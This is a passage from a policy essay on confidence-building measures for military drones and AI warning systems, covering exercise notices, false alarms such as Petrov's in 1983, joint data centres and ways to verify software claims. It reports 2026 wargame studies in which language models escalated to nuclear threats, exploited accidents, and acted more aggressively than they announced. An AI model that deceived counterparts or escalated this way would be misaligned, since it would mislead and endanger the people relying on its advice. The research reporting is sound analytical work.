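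A boat whose radio has failed cannot send the signal, and its owner may not know that it needs to. Extending existing rules to drones unchanged would also cause a problem, because the 2014 memorandum between the United States and China says that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. An agreement on rogue vehicles would need an exception.

States could also keep autonomous vehicles out of places where encounters are likely to go badly. Horowitz and Scharre mention demilitarised zones, airliner routes and disputed waters. Breaches would often be visible, because a rival's sensors can detect an aircraft or surface vessel in a forbidden area. But the most dangerous places are the disputed ones, and a government may fear that keeping its drones out would weaken its claim. The idea works best where states already agree that an area is in dispute and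 have some arrangement for keeping their forces apart.

Shugart's version would require less of governments, since they would not have to accept a permanent line on the map. States would agree in advance on types of area where uncrewed vehicles should operate unarmed, and either side could announce specific areas when tension rose. However, a government would have to disarm some of its vehicles during a crisis, when it would want them armed.

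### The CNAS exercise

CNAS tried out such measures at a workshop in Washington in 2023. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, had given $100,000 for the project, and another fund gave the same amount on its advice. A Founders Pledge staff member attended and wrote an account. Participants included current and former senior American officials, serving and retired military officers, diplomats, researchers and AI experts from leading companies. The account mentions no Chinese officials, so people who knew China mostly had to imagine how Beijing would react.

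Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran the exercise, which was set in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed vehicles in the area. Schneider divided the participants into groups, told each group which confidence-building measures were already in force, and asked how the crisis might develop. The measures differed between groups, which let the organisers compare them.

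According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed vehicles even if China refused them or agreed and then cheated. Shugart told the website that Washington "likely isn't giving away much", since it would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway. Allies could also use a public declaration to pressure China. Even if only one side's vehicles behave predictably, there are fewer ways for an encounter to go wrong.

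However, Shugart reports that the measures may be ineffective in a full crisis, partly because states can use drones to avoid escalation. Strategists call the steps a government can take under pressure, from protest to open war, an escalation ladder. Without drones, the gap between shadowing a rival's ship and killing its sailors is large. Shooting down an aerial drone falls in that gap, and Shugart calls it a "half-rung". It shows resolve, and the other side can accept the loss without having to respond to deaths.

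A rule that protects drones removes this option. Leaders deciding how to respond would have to break the rule, do nothing or put crews at risk. They might well break it, and according to the study, the other side could then treat the breach as a reason to escalate. A rule that prevents accidents in normal times might therefore make a crisis worse.

The Black Sea incident fits this account fairly well, because the United States lost an aircraft but nobody was killed. In 2001, by contrast, a Chinese fighter collided with a crewed American EP-3 spy plane. That dispute was much harder to settle because the Chinese pilot died and China held the American crew after their emergency landing on Hainan Island.

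Losing drones will not always calm a crisis, because both sides would need to see the losses as a gesture, and the side that lost its surveillance is the least likely to see them that way. If a navy relies on fifty drones to see what a rival's fleet is doing and loses forty of them in an hour, it has reason to suspect that an attack is starting.

The exercise is limited evidence because it was one event and recorded what experts thought governments would do. Founders Pledge quotes a participant who believed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than ever before. The explanation for the crisis finding is more convincing than the exercise, because it follows from the fact that losing a machine harms few people, if any.

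### What CNAS recommends

CNAS (2024) recommended closing the gaps in existing agreements before writing ambitious new ones. The 2014 memorandum's definition of a military vessel appears to exclude uncrewed warships. Its rule against shining lasers at people on the other side does not cover blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link. Collision rules at sea also require a lookout, which an uncrewed ship cannot provide in the ordinary way.

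Shugart would have Washington move in steps. It would begin by declaring, together with allies such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines, that its uncrewed vehicles will follow the existing rules. It would then ask China for short amendments that extend those rules to uncrewed vehicles. A fuller agreement would come last. Its provisions would include

- radio frequencies on which crews can communicate with uncrewed vehicles or their operators, where feasible;
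- no blinding of navigation sensors and no interference with communications;
- a duty to fly uncrewed aircraft in ways that minimise danger to others;
- a ban on carrying nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear ban at any time. This deals honestly with the crisis problem, even though it looks like a large loophole. A state that wanted to use the half-rung could suspend the rules instead of breaking them, and the suspension would warn its rival. But if states suspended the rules every few weeks, the warning would soon mean as little as Russia's evasive answers about its exercises did by 2022.

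Shugart concedes that a U.S.-led declaration might make China more suspicious, and China already rejects the 2014 rules in parts of the South China Sea.

### Is a trial like a missile test?

The 1988 agreement on missile launches would be hard to copy for tests of autonomous systems. It has worked for almost four decades because a launch is rare, has an obvious beginning and appears on the other side's sensors. Most work on autonomy has none of these features.

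A developer with 40 drones that each fly five times a day would make 1,000 flights in a five-day week. If it had to announce every flight, the few that mattered would be hard to pick out. Many more trials take place entirely on computers. Software can also change without any trial that an outsider could see. A navy could update 500 boats in port overnight and change how all of them react to a foreign warship. An agreement that required notice of every new version would depend entirely on the owner's honesty, and states would argue about which changes were large enough to count as a new version.

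Observers can also confirm less about a test of autonomy than about a launch. American satellites can check everything that matters to Washington in a Russian launch notice. If China announced a trial of boats that navigate autonomously, American radar could confirm that the boats were there but not that software was steering them, because a person might be steering from shore.

A notice should therefore describe the vehicles' outward behavior. The 2024 study's list of verifiable items is a good guide. A rival can often check a vehicle's position, speed, altitude, markings and radio broadcasts, and sometimes whether it is armed. It usually cannot check how many vehicles are in an area, who owns each one or how they will react in an emergency. It can partly verify the number of aircraft flying together within radar range, so a notification threshold for large groups could still work near a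 border.

By these criteria, three kinds of trial are similar enough to missile launches to justify a notice: those with live weapons, those in disputed waters or airspace, and those with very large groups of vehicles. The details below are illustrative, and no government has agreed to them.

| Activity | How often | What a rival can confirm | Possible notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulations and software updates | Constantly | Almost nothing | None |
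| Unarmed trials on a state's own ranges, far from any border | Often daily | Little | None |
| Live firing in or over international waters | Occasionally | Place, time and explosions | Each trial, three to five days ahead |
| Patrols or trials in disputed waters or airspace | Daily in some places | Position, speed and markings, but seldom for underwater vehicles | One standing notice, updated when the pattern changes |
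| More than 200 uncrewed aircraft flying in a day near a border | Uncommon in peacetime | Area, dates and rough numbers | Each trial, about a week ahead |

Live firing is the easiest case, because navies already warn of it under the 1972 agreement. If software chooses the target in a trial, the warning would also need to state whether an operator can stop the weapon after launch. A rival could not verify this, but a ship's captain would keep further away if told that the weapon could not be stopped.

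Disputed areas matter most, but the missile model suits them least because patrols there are routine. A standing notice could include the lost-contact rule and the duty officer's number from the invented Amber Heron form, along with a maximum speed and a minimum distance from foreign ships. If a boat came within 200 metres of a destroyer after its owner had promised to keep it 2,000 metres away, the captain would know something was wrong, but not whether the cause was a fault or an order. Stating that the notice does not affect anyone's territorial claims would make it easier for states to send.

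Underwater vehicles would largely escape observation. They came up repeatedly at the CNAS workshop, and Baker expects them to become smaller and stealthier. An unannounced vehicle would usually go unnoticed, so neither side could tell whether the other was keeping its commitments.

Foreign observers would add less than they do at an army exercise, because they would see only what one version of the software does on one day, in conditions the host has chosen. At sea, a rival's ships can lawfully watch from a distance without an invitation. A notice would tell them where to go, which testing states may dislike. If a rival's crew crowds an autonomous boat and records how it reacts, it can learn about the programming the owner wanted to protect. The notice could include a minimum distance for watching ships. Otherwise, the owner can test on its own closed range, where a neighbour is unlikely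 to mistake the trial for an attack.

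## Could states reduce false alarms from algorithmic warning?

A neighbour's warning software may mistake an exercise for an attack. The state holding the exercise cannot fix that software and may not know it exists, but it can influence the information that goes into it.

A warning system starts from indicators, observable things that tend to precede an attack. A learning algorithm or analysts give each indicator a weight, software adds up the weights of those present, and a score above a set level triggers an alert. Suppose tanks leaving barracks count 20 points, fuel and ammunition near the border 20, field hospitals 15, bridging equipment 10, cancelled leave 10 and blood supplies moving forward 25. A large exercise with tanks, fuel, hospitals and bridges scores 65. If the alert level is 60, the exercise sets off a false alarm. Raising the level to 70 prevents that, but the software then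 misses an attacker who waits until the last day to move blood forward and cancel leave, because that army also scores 65 until then.

A person then has to judge the alert. That person may have days if an army is gathering over weeks, but hardly any time if the alert is about a missile attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimated that Soviet leaders in the early 1980s would usually have had ten minutes at most to choose a response.

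### RYAN

The Soviet programme RYAN, whose name stood for a surprise nuclear missile attack, consisted of a campaign to collect signs of American war preparations and a computer model. A CIA study (1997) dates the campaign to a Soviet intelligence alert in 1981. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and, according to the American board, put it into use in 1979.

The model held 40,000 weighted items of data on military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures, and the state planning committee supplied secret ones on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The model reduced the data to one number, the Soviet Union's power as a percentage of America's. The KGB's experts thought 60 was safe and 70 comfortable. If the number fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the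 political leaders that the country's security could not be guaranteed. By 1984 it had fallen to 45.

The Politburo reportedly received the results every month. The board suspected that the results appealed to Politburo members because almost all of them had trained as engineers. According to a partly blacked-out passage, the Soviet Union would attack first within weeks of falling below 40. But the board found no sign that the Politburo had made such plans, and it could not tell how much the model influenced policy. Miles's finding that RYAN was still a research project in 1983 suggests that it had little influence.

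The model measured relative strength, and its main weakness was the KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. More accurate data could not have corrected that assumption. A poor year for the Soviet economy could have lowered the score even if American forces had not moved. Exercise notices would not have affected the model, although they might have helped the officers who were collecting signs of war preparations.

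Those officers also had to deal with misleading information from the other side. The board quotes the FBI as saying that American agencies had used double agents to pass on material about military programmes that could suggest plans for a pre-emptive attack. Deceiving a rival's intelligence service may bring an advantage in peacetime, but it can also contribute to a false alarm.

### The satellite alarm of September 1983

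The best-known false alarm came from a system that measured something much more concrete. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at a command centre south of Moscow reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch in the United States. Within minutes, the total had reached five. The system automatically passed the alarm up the chain of command. Podvig writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that the crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's visual picture did not show the launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported that the alarm was false.

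Petrov doubted the warning because he thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in that tense autumn, and expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellites had entered service less than a year earlier and that false alarms happened.

An official inquiry found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests how this happened. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally kept out reflected sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds may have reflected sunlight straight into the sensor. The Soviet Union apparently responded by adding a satellite that viewed the missile fields from a second angle. An exercise notice could not have prevented this error,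 because there was no military activity to announce.

Podvig thinks popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerate the danger, since Soviet procedure was generally to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Other officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false too. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

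That is encouraging evidence about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But Podvig explains that Soviet operators were sceptical partly because their equipment was unreliable. An officer whose software had been right 500 times in a row would have less reason to look at the raw picture. Better software may therefore produce fewer false alarms while making people more likely to believe the ones that remain. Too much doubt is also dangerous, since an officer who has dismissed twenty false alarms may dismiss a real warning.

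### What language models add

Modern AI can process far more data than RYAN's clerks could enter. In the UNIDIR report *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) describe tools that analyse large volumes of intelligence and improve threat detection. They also warn that faster decisions increase the risk of miscalculation. Their account is general, and militaries have obvious reasons not to publish their warning systems' error rates.

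Language models could also summarise the intelligence for an officer and suggest a response. Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would not rule this out, because a person would still decide. Two experiments from 2026 suggest how such advice might go wrong.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. For each of these crises, the model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added a sentence about a threat to that country's survival. They asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

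The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Individual models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Some of this variation came from the test itself, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that lets answers vary. But an officer who asks once in a crisis will see one answer with a reasonable explanation, and no sign that asking again might produce a different one. Asking five times and showing the officer all the answers would be an easy precaution.

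In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, as if an order had gone wrong, and only the side whose action was changed learned of it.

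Such accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and the opponent could not tell them from deliberate moves. Some models produced plans to exploit the confusion. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

These results come from models that their developers have since replaced, and the models were playing leaders in a game with a winner, not reading satellite data. The accidents in Payne's games still resemble false alarms closely enough to be worrying, because a side that sees only the action has to guess the intention, and in these games the guess often led to further escalation.

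### Why most alarms would be false

Even accurate software will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one in every 1,000 troop concentrations precedes an attack. The software catches 95 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. In 1,000 concentrations it will on average flag 0.95 real attacks and 999 × 0.02 = 19.98 harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

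0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 19.98) ≈ 4.5 per cent.

Now suppose states announce 95 per cent of harmless exercises but only 30 per cent of the concentrations that precede an attack. The software makes mistakes equally often with both groups. The table multiplies everything by 200 to get whole numbers, so it covers 200,000 concentrations, 200 of which precede an attack.

| | Alarms | Real attacks among them | Chance that an alarm is right |
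| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All concentrations | 4,186 | 190 | 4.5% |
| With a notice | 3,853 | 57 | 1.5% |
| Without a notice | 333 | 133 | 40% |

Analysts who start with the unannounced concentrations would examine 333 alarms instead of 4,186 and find 70 per cent of the attacks that the software caught. Without notices, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.14 per cent for 40 per cent of alarms to be correct.

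This improvement also creates a danger. No sensible government would start a war over an alarm with a 4.5 per cent chance of being right. But an unannounced alarm now has a 40 per cent chance of being right, which is about the level at which striking first began to look better in the invented example at the start, and 200 of the 333 unannounced alarms are still false.

The improvement also depends on attackers announcing less often than other states. If attackers also announced 95 per cent of the time, an alarm would be right 4.5 per cent of the time, whether or not there was a notice.

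### Getting the notice to the software

Warning software needs a notice's coordinates, dates and numbers in fixed fields, whereas a diplomat can read them in a letter. Vienna Document notices already contain most of this information. States would have to agree on one format, give each notice a reference number so that a correction replaces the right one, and sign it electronically so that nobody else can send a false notice in their name.

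The notice must also reach the people and computers that judge the alarm, which Norway's 1995 notice probably failed to do. (Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the nuclear briefcase during that alarm.) Notice can also fail to reach the right people within a single country's military. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East was showing the system to a visiting party official and ran its main computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Headquarters cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

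Once a notice is in the system, software can compare it with what satellites and other sensors find. The rules below are illustrative, and no state has adopted them.

| What the sensors find | What the analyst should see |
| --- | --- |
| Place, dates and size fit the notice | The alarm, marked as announced, with a lower estimate of the risk |
| Clearly more tanks than the notice allows, after allowing for counting errors | A higher estimate and a prompt to ask for an explanation |
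| Troops outside the announced area | A higher estimate and the distance to the border |
| Troops still present after the end date | A higher estimate that rises each day |

The last rule would have applied to Belarus in February 2022, when Russian troops stayed after the announced end of the Union Resolve exercise. In every row the analyst still sees the alarm, because if software deleted alarms that matched a notice, an attacker could suppress its neighbour's alarms by announcing an exercise.

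### The shared centre that never opened

States could also share what their sensors detect. A second sensor helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same invented error rates, an alarm raised by two independent systems would be right about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for one. RAND notes that American and Russian missile warning systems already compare satellite and radar data, because either can be wrong alone. In a paper for the Cato Institute, Forden counted four false alerts of nuclear war in twenty years. Reliable satellites showed that there was no attack in three of them, but satellite errors caused the fourth, in 1983.

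The planned Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow would have let each side check its warnings against data from the other's sensors. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), each state would send data on the launches it detected, in near real time if possible, without revealing which sensor had made the detection. Reports would follow a fixed, machine-readable format giving the time to the minute, the latitude and longitude, the general type of missile, its direction, the expected impact and whether there was one launch or several.

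The centre was to cover long-range missiles and space rockets first, then shorter-range missiles, and finally launches by other countries that might cause confusion. It would also have kept a database of advance launch notices. Under a second memorandum, signed in December 2000 and described in the Acronym Institute's *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches*, the system for these notices would have run from the same building, so officers could have compared a launch with its notice on the spot.

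The dispute over tax and liability that held up the centre arose because the two governments signed the agreement before settling either question. They agreed that construction could not begin until the liability agreements were in force, which meant either side could block it through a separate dispute. The centre was supposed to open within a year. In 2001 a Pentagon official, Philip Jamison, said that Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction, Fox News reported. American officials feared that agreeing would set a precedent for other projects.

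The two countries had shown that they could run a joint centre. The Federation of American Scientists describes the permanent centre as building on a temporary one that operated successfully over the new year of 2000, when people feared that computers would fail. The temporary centre was set up for a fixed date and a danger that neither side had created.

Forden raised a more serious objection than tax. He argued that Russian officers would not rely on American data when relations were tense, and that Washington should help Russia repair its own warning satellites. An American assurance that no American missiles are flying would indeed do little to reassure someone who suspects an American attack. The exchange would work better for launches by third countries and for isolated incidents like the 1995 rocket launch. Repairing each side's own sensors would do more to reduce fear of a surprise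 attack by the other.

The idea of a joint centre has resurfaced in recent years. A joint US-Russian study in the National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021) suggested a centre, perhaps a virtual one, to pool information on space and cyber operations, but concluded that the two governments did not trust each other enough for official talks. A virtual centre would at least avoid the disputes over a building. Small Wars Journal's *Missile Defense, The Future of Arms Control, and the Three-Body Problem* (2026) proposes joint data centres as part of a three-way arrangement including China, now that New START has expired.

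### Asking before acting

States could promise not to raise their alert level because of software alone. Before acting, an officer would check the raw data, as Petrov's crew did, and call the other side. There is time to do this when an army is gathering near a border. Some precautions, such as moving aircraft to other airfields, might be sensible in the meantime, but the other side could mistake them for preparations to attack. The two states could agree in peacetime which precautions they regard as defensive.

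A call is more useful if the caller asks for something that an attacker would not want to give. Suppose that, in the 333 unannounced alarms, nine in ten states with harmless exercises let inspectors in within two days but only one in ten attackers does. A refusal then raises the chance that an alarm is right from 40 to about 86 per cent, while a visit lowers it to about 7 per cent. However, a real attacker gains up to two days while the neighbour waits, so a small country that an army could overrun in that time might refuse to promise to wait.

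The telephone lines exist, although China has cut off its own during past disputes. Washington and Moscow restored a high-level military channel in February 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026).

For missiles, there may be time for one call or none, so the best protection is a procedure like the Soviet one, which did not require leaders to act on a warning alone. Podvig notes that since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use once Russia receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, though he doubts that this has become the main plan.

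Software could also present its results in a way that discourages haste. After studying the 1983 war scare, the American board recommended that analysts put figures on both the likelihood of each explanation of a rival's behaviour and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Instead of a score of 65 points, which gives neither figure, the software might show a 4.5 per cent chance of attack, the likely losses from waiting a day, and the likely losses from going on alert if the other side is only exercising.

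A state that has gone on alert because of a fault will want its rival to believe that a fault was the cause. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) argues that claims of malfunction are more credible if a state has already disclosed the weakness responsible. Disclosing weaknesses is probably harder for warning software than for most systems, because a rival could use knowledge of what the software misses to hide an attack.

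### Using notices to deceive the software

If attackers know that a notice lowers the neighbour's alarm, they have a reason to send one. In the invented example, suppose 99 per cent of attackers now send notices, while other states still announce 95 per cent of their exercises. An alarm with a notice would then be right 4.7 per cent of the time, and one without a notice less than 1 per cent. Software that still used the old figures would put these chances at 1.5 and 40 per cent, understating the risk when there was a notice and overstating it when there was none.

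Training the system on past data would not fix this. Twenty years of notices might include thousands of announced exercises and no announced attack, so the system would treat a notice as a sign of safety. The 30 per cent in the example is a guess about how a future attacker would behave, and someone has to choose it. A cautious military would choose a high figure and limit how far any notice can lower an alarm.

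A patient attacker can also build a record of reliability before deceiving its opponent. In Payne's games, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did what it announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at the middle levels its actions were more aggressive than its announcements 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents had this pattern in their record of earlier turns but did not adapt to it. In another game, Google's Gemini 3 Flash noted that its opponent's empty threats might hide a real strike, then predicted restraint just before a nuclear attack. Egypt's repeated exercises before the 1973 war misled human analysts in a similar way.

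An attacker could instead send too many notices, or very broad ones. If a state announced exercises in every training area for the whole year, almost any movement would match a notice. The Soviet notice of 1981, which covered an area roughly as large as Poland, would have had much the same effect on warning software. States could limit the size of an announced area and the length of an exercise, and the software could give less weight to notices from a state that often announces exercises it does not hold.

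The strongest safeguard is to let a notice change the warning score only slightly and give most of the weight to what other states can check as a result. An attacker can easily file a false notice. If inspectors count the 260 tanks listed in the notice, and the tanks leave on the stated day, the neighbour has evidence that would have been hard to fake. But inspectors cannot visit every exercise under a quota of three visits a year, and an army can still attack days after passing an inspection.

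## How could a notice about software be checked?

The invented Amber Heron notice says that software proposes targets and an operator approves each mock attack. This is the one line that no inspector could easily confirm. Four inspectors could count the brigade's 40 tanks in an afternoon, but to check the line about targets, they would have to find out what a program does when its workings are hidden from them, including on the days after they leave.

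Arms control inspectors have usually had something physical to look for. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, watching every departing truck to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 missile. Inspectors also had equipment that distinguished missile types by their neutron emissions. AI offers nothing comparable to measure, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) notes that a "smart" weapon may look much like a "dumb" one of the same kind. Its owner can also update the software after the inspectors leave, which is far quicker than building another missile.

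Some statements in a notice are still easier to check than others:

| What the claim is about | Example | What an outsider could use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outward behaviour | The boats stay 2,000 metres from foreign ships | Radar, satellites, a live demonstration |
| Procedure | The navy retests the boats after every software update | Published rules, test standards, records, staff |
| Code or model | The software cannot fire without a person's approval | Inspection of the software or chips, cryptographic checks |

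### What sensors and visitors can see

Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules about distance, which radar can check, and rules about size, range or payload. States that feared swarms of small drones hunting soldiers could ban all armed small drones, because a ban on only the autonomous ones would be hard to police. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile in this way, although the worry was about nuclear warheads. A notice could likewise give the number of armed aircraft above a certain weight and omit how autonomous they are.

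Satellites have been used for decades to check claims about military exercises, but they are much less useful for checking claims about software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and open-source information only as supplements to other methods, even for monitoring AI data centres, which are large buildings that use a lot of power.

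Open sources work best when a military is willing to talk, as the American general in Bavaria was about the 1,900 drones. Otherwise, outsiders have little evidence. *Trust by Design?* cites reports that some Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system suggested. Israel has not disclosed how its systems or procedures work, so outsiders cannot tell whether those reports describe typical practice.

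The same paper proposes inviting foreign experts to watch a defensive AI system at work, as an easy first step. The closest precedent is the Vienna Document's demonstration of new types of weapon, but a boat's software, unlike those weapons, can change overnight.

A demonstration also contains too few runs to show that a machine is reliable. Suppose a navy shows its visitors 20 meetings between its boat and another ship, and the boat's software misjudges one meeting in 100. The chance that all 20 go well is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, so the visitors would probably see no errors and go home reassured. In the earlier example of armed vehicles meant to shoot second, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 was too high. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below that, the visitors would have to watch about 30,000 meetings without an error.

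Demonstrations are more useful for checking a single promised response. If the owner says the boat stops when it loses radio contact, observers could choose a moment and ask the host to cut the link. A successful test would show that the boat can stop and that the owner has programmed it to do so.

### Published tests and shared standards

A claim about procedure concerns people: who tests a system, what they write down and who approves its use. The most detailed list of such procedures is CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), on which American, Indian, European and Chinese experts agreed after nearly two years of unofficial talks. Its 22 practices include

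- testing in conditions as close as possible to real operations;
- retesting throughout a system's life, and before each move to a different operating environment;
- teams that attack the system to find errors nobody expected;
- trials of whether human operators can actually supervise it.

The talks tested whether experts from rival countries could agree on a text. They did not test whether the practices work on a weapon.

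The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), also recommends that states publish their criteria for how rigorous a test must be and how serious an accident is, along with their standards for legal reviews. The recommendations do not include publishing the results of tests on particular weapons. American policy has a precedent, which Horowitz and Scharre described in their CNAS (2021) report. The US military encourages other states to review the legality of new weapons and tells them how much it values such reviews, but keeps its own reviews secret.

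Published procedures give outsiders a standard for judging a state's conduct. If a navy announces that it retests its boats before using them in new waters, and boats that it has tried only in the Baltic appear in the South China Sea a week later, a rival can ask when it tested them there. But a government can publish a rule and ignore it, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a navy had spent a week retesting boats in a closed hangar or had done no retesting at all.

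The people who work on the software know whether a notice about it is true. Baker and colleagues, writing about AI companies and data centres, count interviews and protected whistleblowers among the methods that states could use soonest, because these need no new technology. But a naval engineer who told a rival government that the navy had skipped its tests would probably go to prison, so for weapons this method would depend heavily on spies.

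Common standards would at least settle what "tested" means. One military might use the word for a hundred simulated runs, and another for a thousand hours at sea under jamming. Horowitz and Scharre call shared military test standards "not enforceable or verifiable", but think they could give like-minded states a basis for cooperation. The CNAS practices recommend borrowing from civilian bodies that already write technical standards. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) collects advice from 49 specialists on testing, training and documentation, but leaves each military to work out the specifics. None of these texts sets out a test that a rival could repeat to compare results.

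### Logs after an incident

After a collision, investigators need to determine whether an order, the program or a steering fault was responsible. A record of the boat's commands, sensor readings and decisions could settle that. *Trust by Design?* recommends that militaries log the use of such systems and review the logs after incidents. The 2024 practices add that states should agree beforehand which incidents to investigate, whether an investigation may go beyond the owner's jurisdiction, and how investigators would see and protect secret information.

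If the cause was a fault, the owner has a good reason to cooperate, because otherwise the rival would believe it was an attack. But the owner keeps the log and could rewrite it.

Cryptography offers a partial remedy. In *AI Verification*, a paper for a Georgetown University research centre, Mittelsteadt (2021) explains the use of hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from any file. The same file always gives the same hash, a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody can work out the file from its hash. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis produce a hash of 64 characters.

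A navy could use this for logs by sending its rival a hash of each boat's log every hour, which would reveal nothing about the contents. After a collision, the navy would give the log to a panel that both sides had accepted, and the panel would compute the hash again. If the two hashes differed, someone had changed the log. The method would not show that the boat's computer had recorded the truth, and it would fail if the log sank with the boat before anyone had copied it.

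*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more thorough version for data centres. A device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would record a hash of everything that passes. An auditor could later pick any hash and require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the auditor.

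Random checks make this practical. If one record in 1,000 is false and the auditor checks 3,200 at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96 per cent.

The same arithmetic would work for a navy's logs. The device is still only a specification, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. The device would need guards or monitors around the building to make sure no cable bypassed it. A data centre could be secured this way, but a drone could not, because it moves about and communicates by radio.

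### Looking inside the software

Mittelsteadt lists three obstacles to checking machine-learning software: states guard it closely, it leaves no visible trace when it runs, and it is too complex for inspectors to understand. Its complexity would remain a problem even if a state opened its code. Researchers study how trained networks reach their outputs, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that their methods cannot yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

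Mittelsteadt proposes avoiding this problem by inspecting only the part of the system relevant to the claim. If a drone's owner says it cannot fire without a person's approval, inspectors leave the navigation software and operating system closed and assume that AI could be anywhere inside them. They open only the part that releases the weapon and trace where its commands come from. If every command to fire has to pass through a short, readable program that accepts it only from the operator, then no AI elsewhere in the drone can fire the weapon, however capable, and the inspectors don't need to understand the AI.

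This is the most promising way to check the line about target approval in the Amber Heron notice, but nobody has shown that it works on a real weapon. Mittelsteadt calls the report "a list of possibilities, not answers" and expects that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide up this way, so engineers would have to design new ones. A simpler inspection would look for specialised AI chips near the weapon, but it would miss small drones that run AI on ordinary processors. Neither inspection would show whether the operator thinks before approving, since someone who approves 350 targets in an hour still satisfies the checkpoint.

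Inspectors could keep a hash of the code and compare it with a new one on the next visit, or install a device that reports changes continuously. Either way, they would learn that the code had changed but not how, and software changes often. Lamberth and Scharre warn that under continuous monitoring, a routine improvement on the eve of a conflict might set off an alarm and convince the other side that its rival was cheating.

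Most recent work on verification is about a related problem, how states could check agreements on very large AI models. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this, from security features in chips to whistleblowers, and find plausible answers to the difficulties they identified. But their scheme covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and they say many of the technologies have not yet been built or tested against serious attacks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals and notes that a single source lists up to a hundred policies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible, but argue that physical access to data centres could often substitute for them.

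The experiments are narrower than the proposals. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) examines how an auditor could re-run a model to check that it produced the output its owner reported. Computers round numbers as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results. Two runs of the same model on the same input may therefore differ in the last digits, and a dishonest owner can hide changes within those differences.

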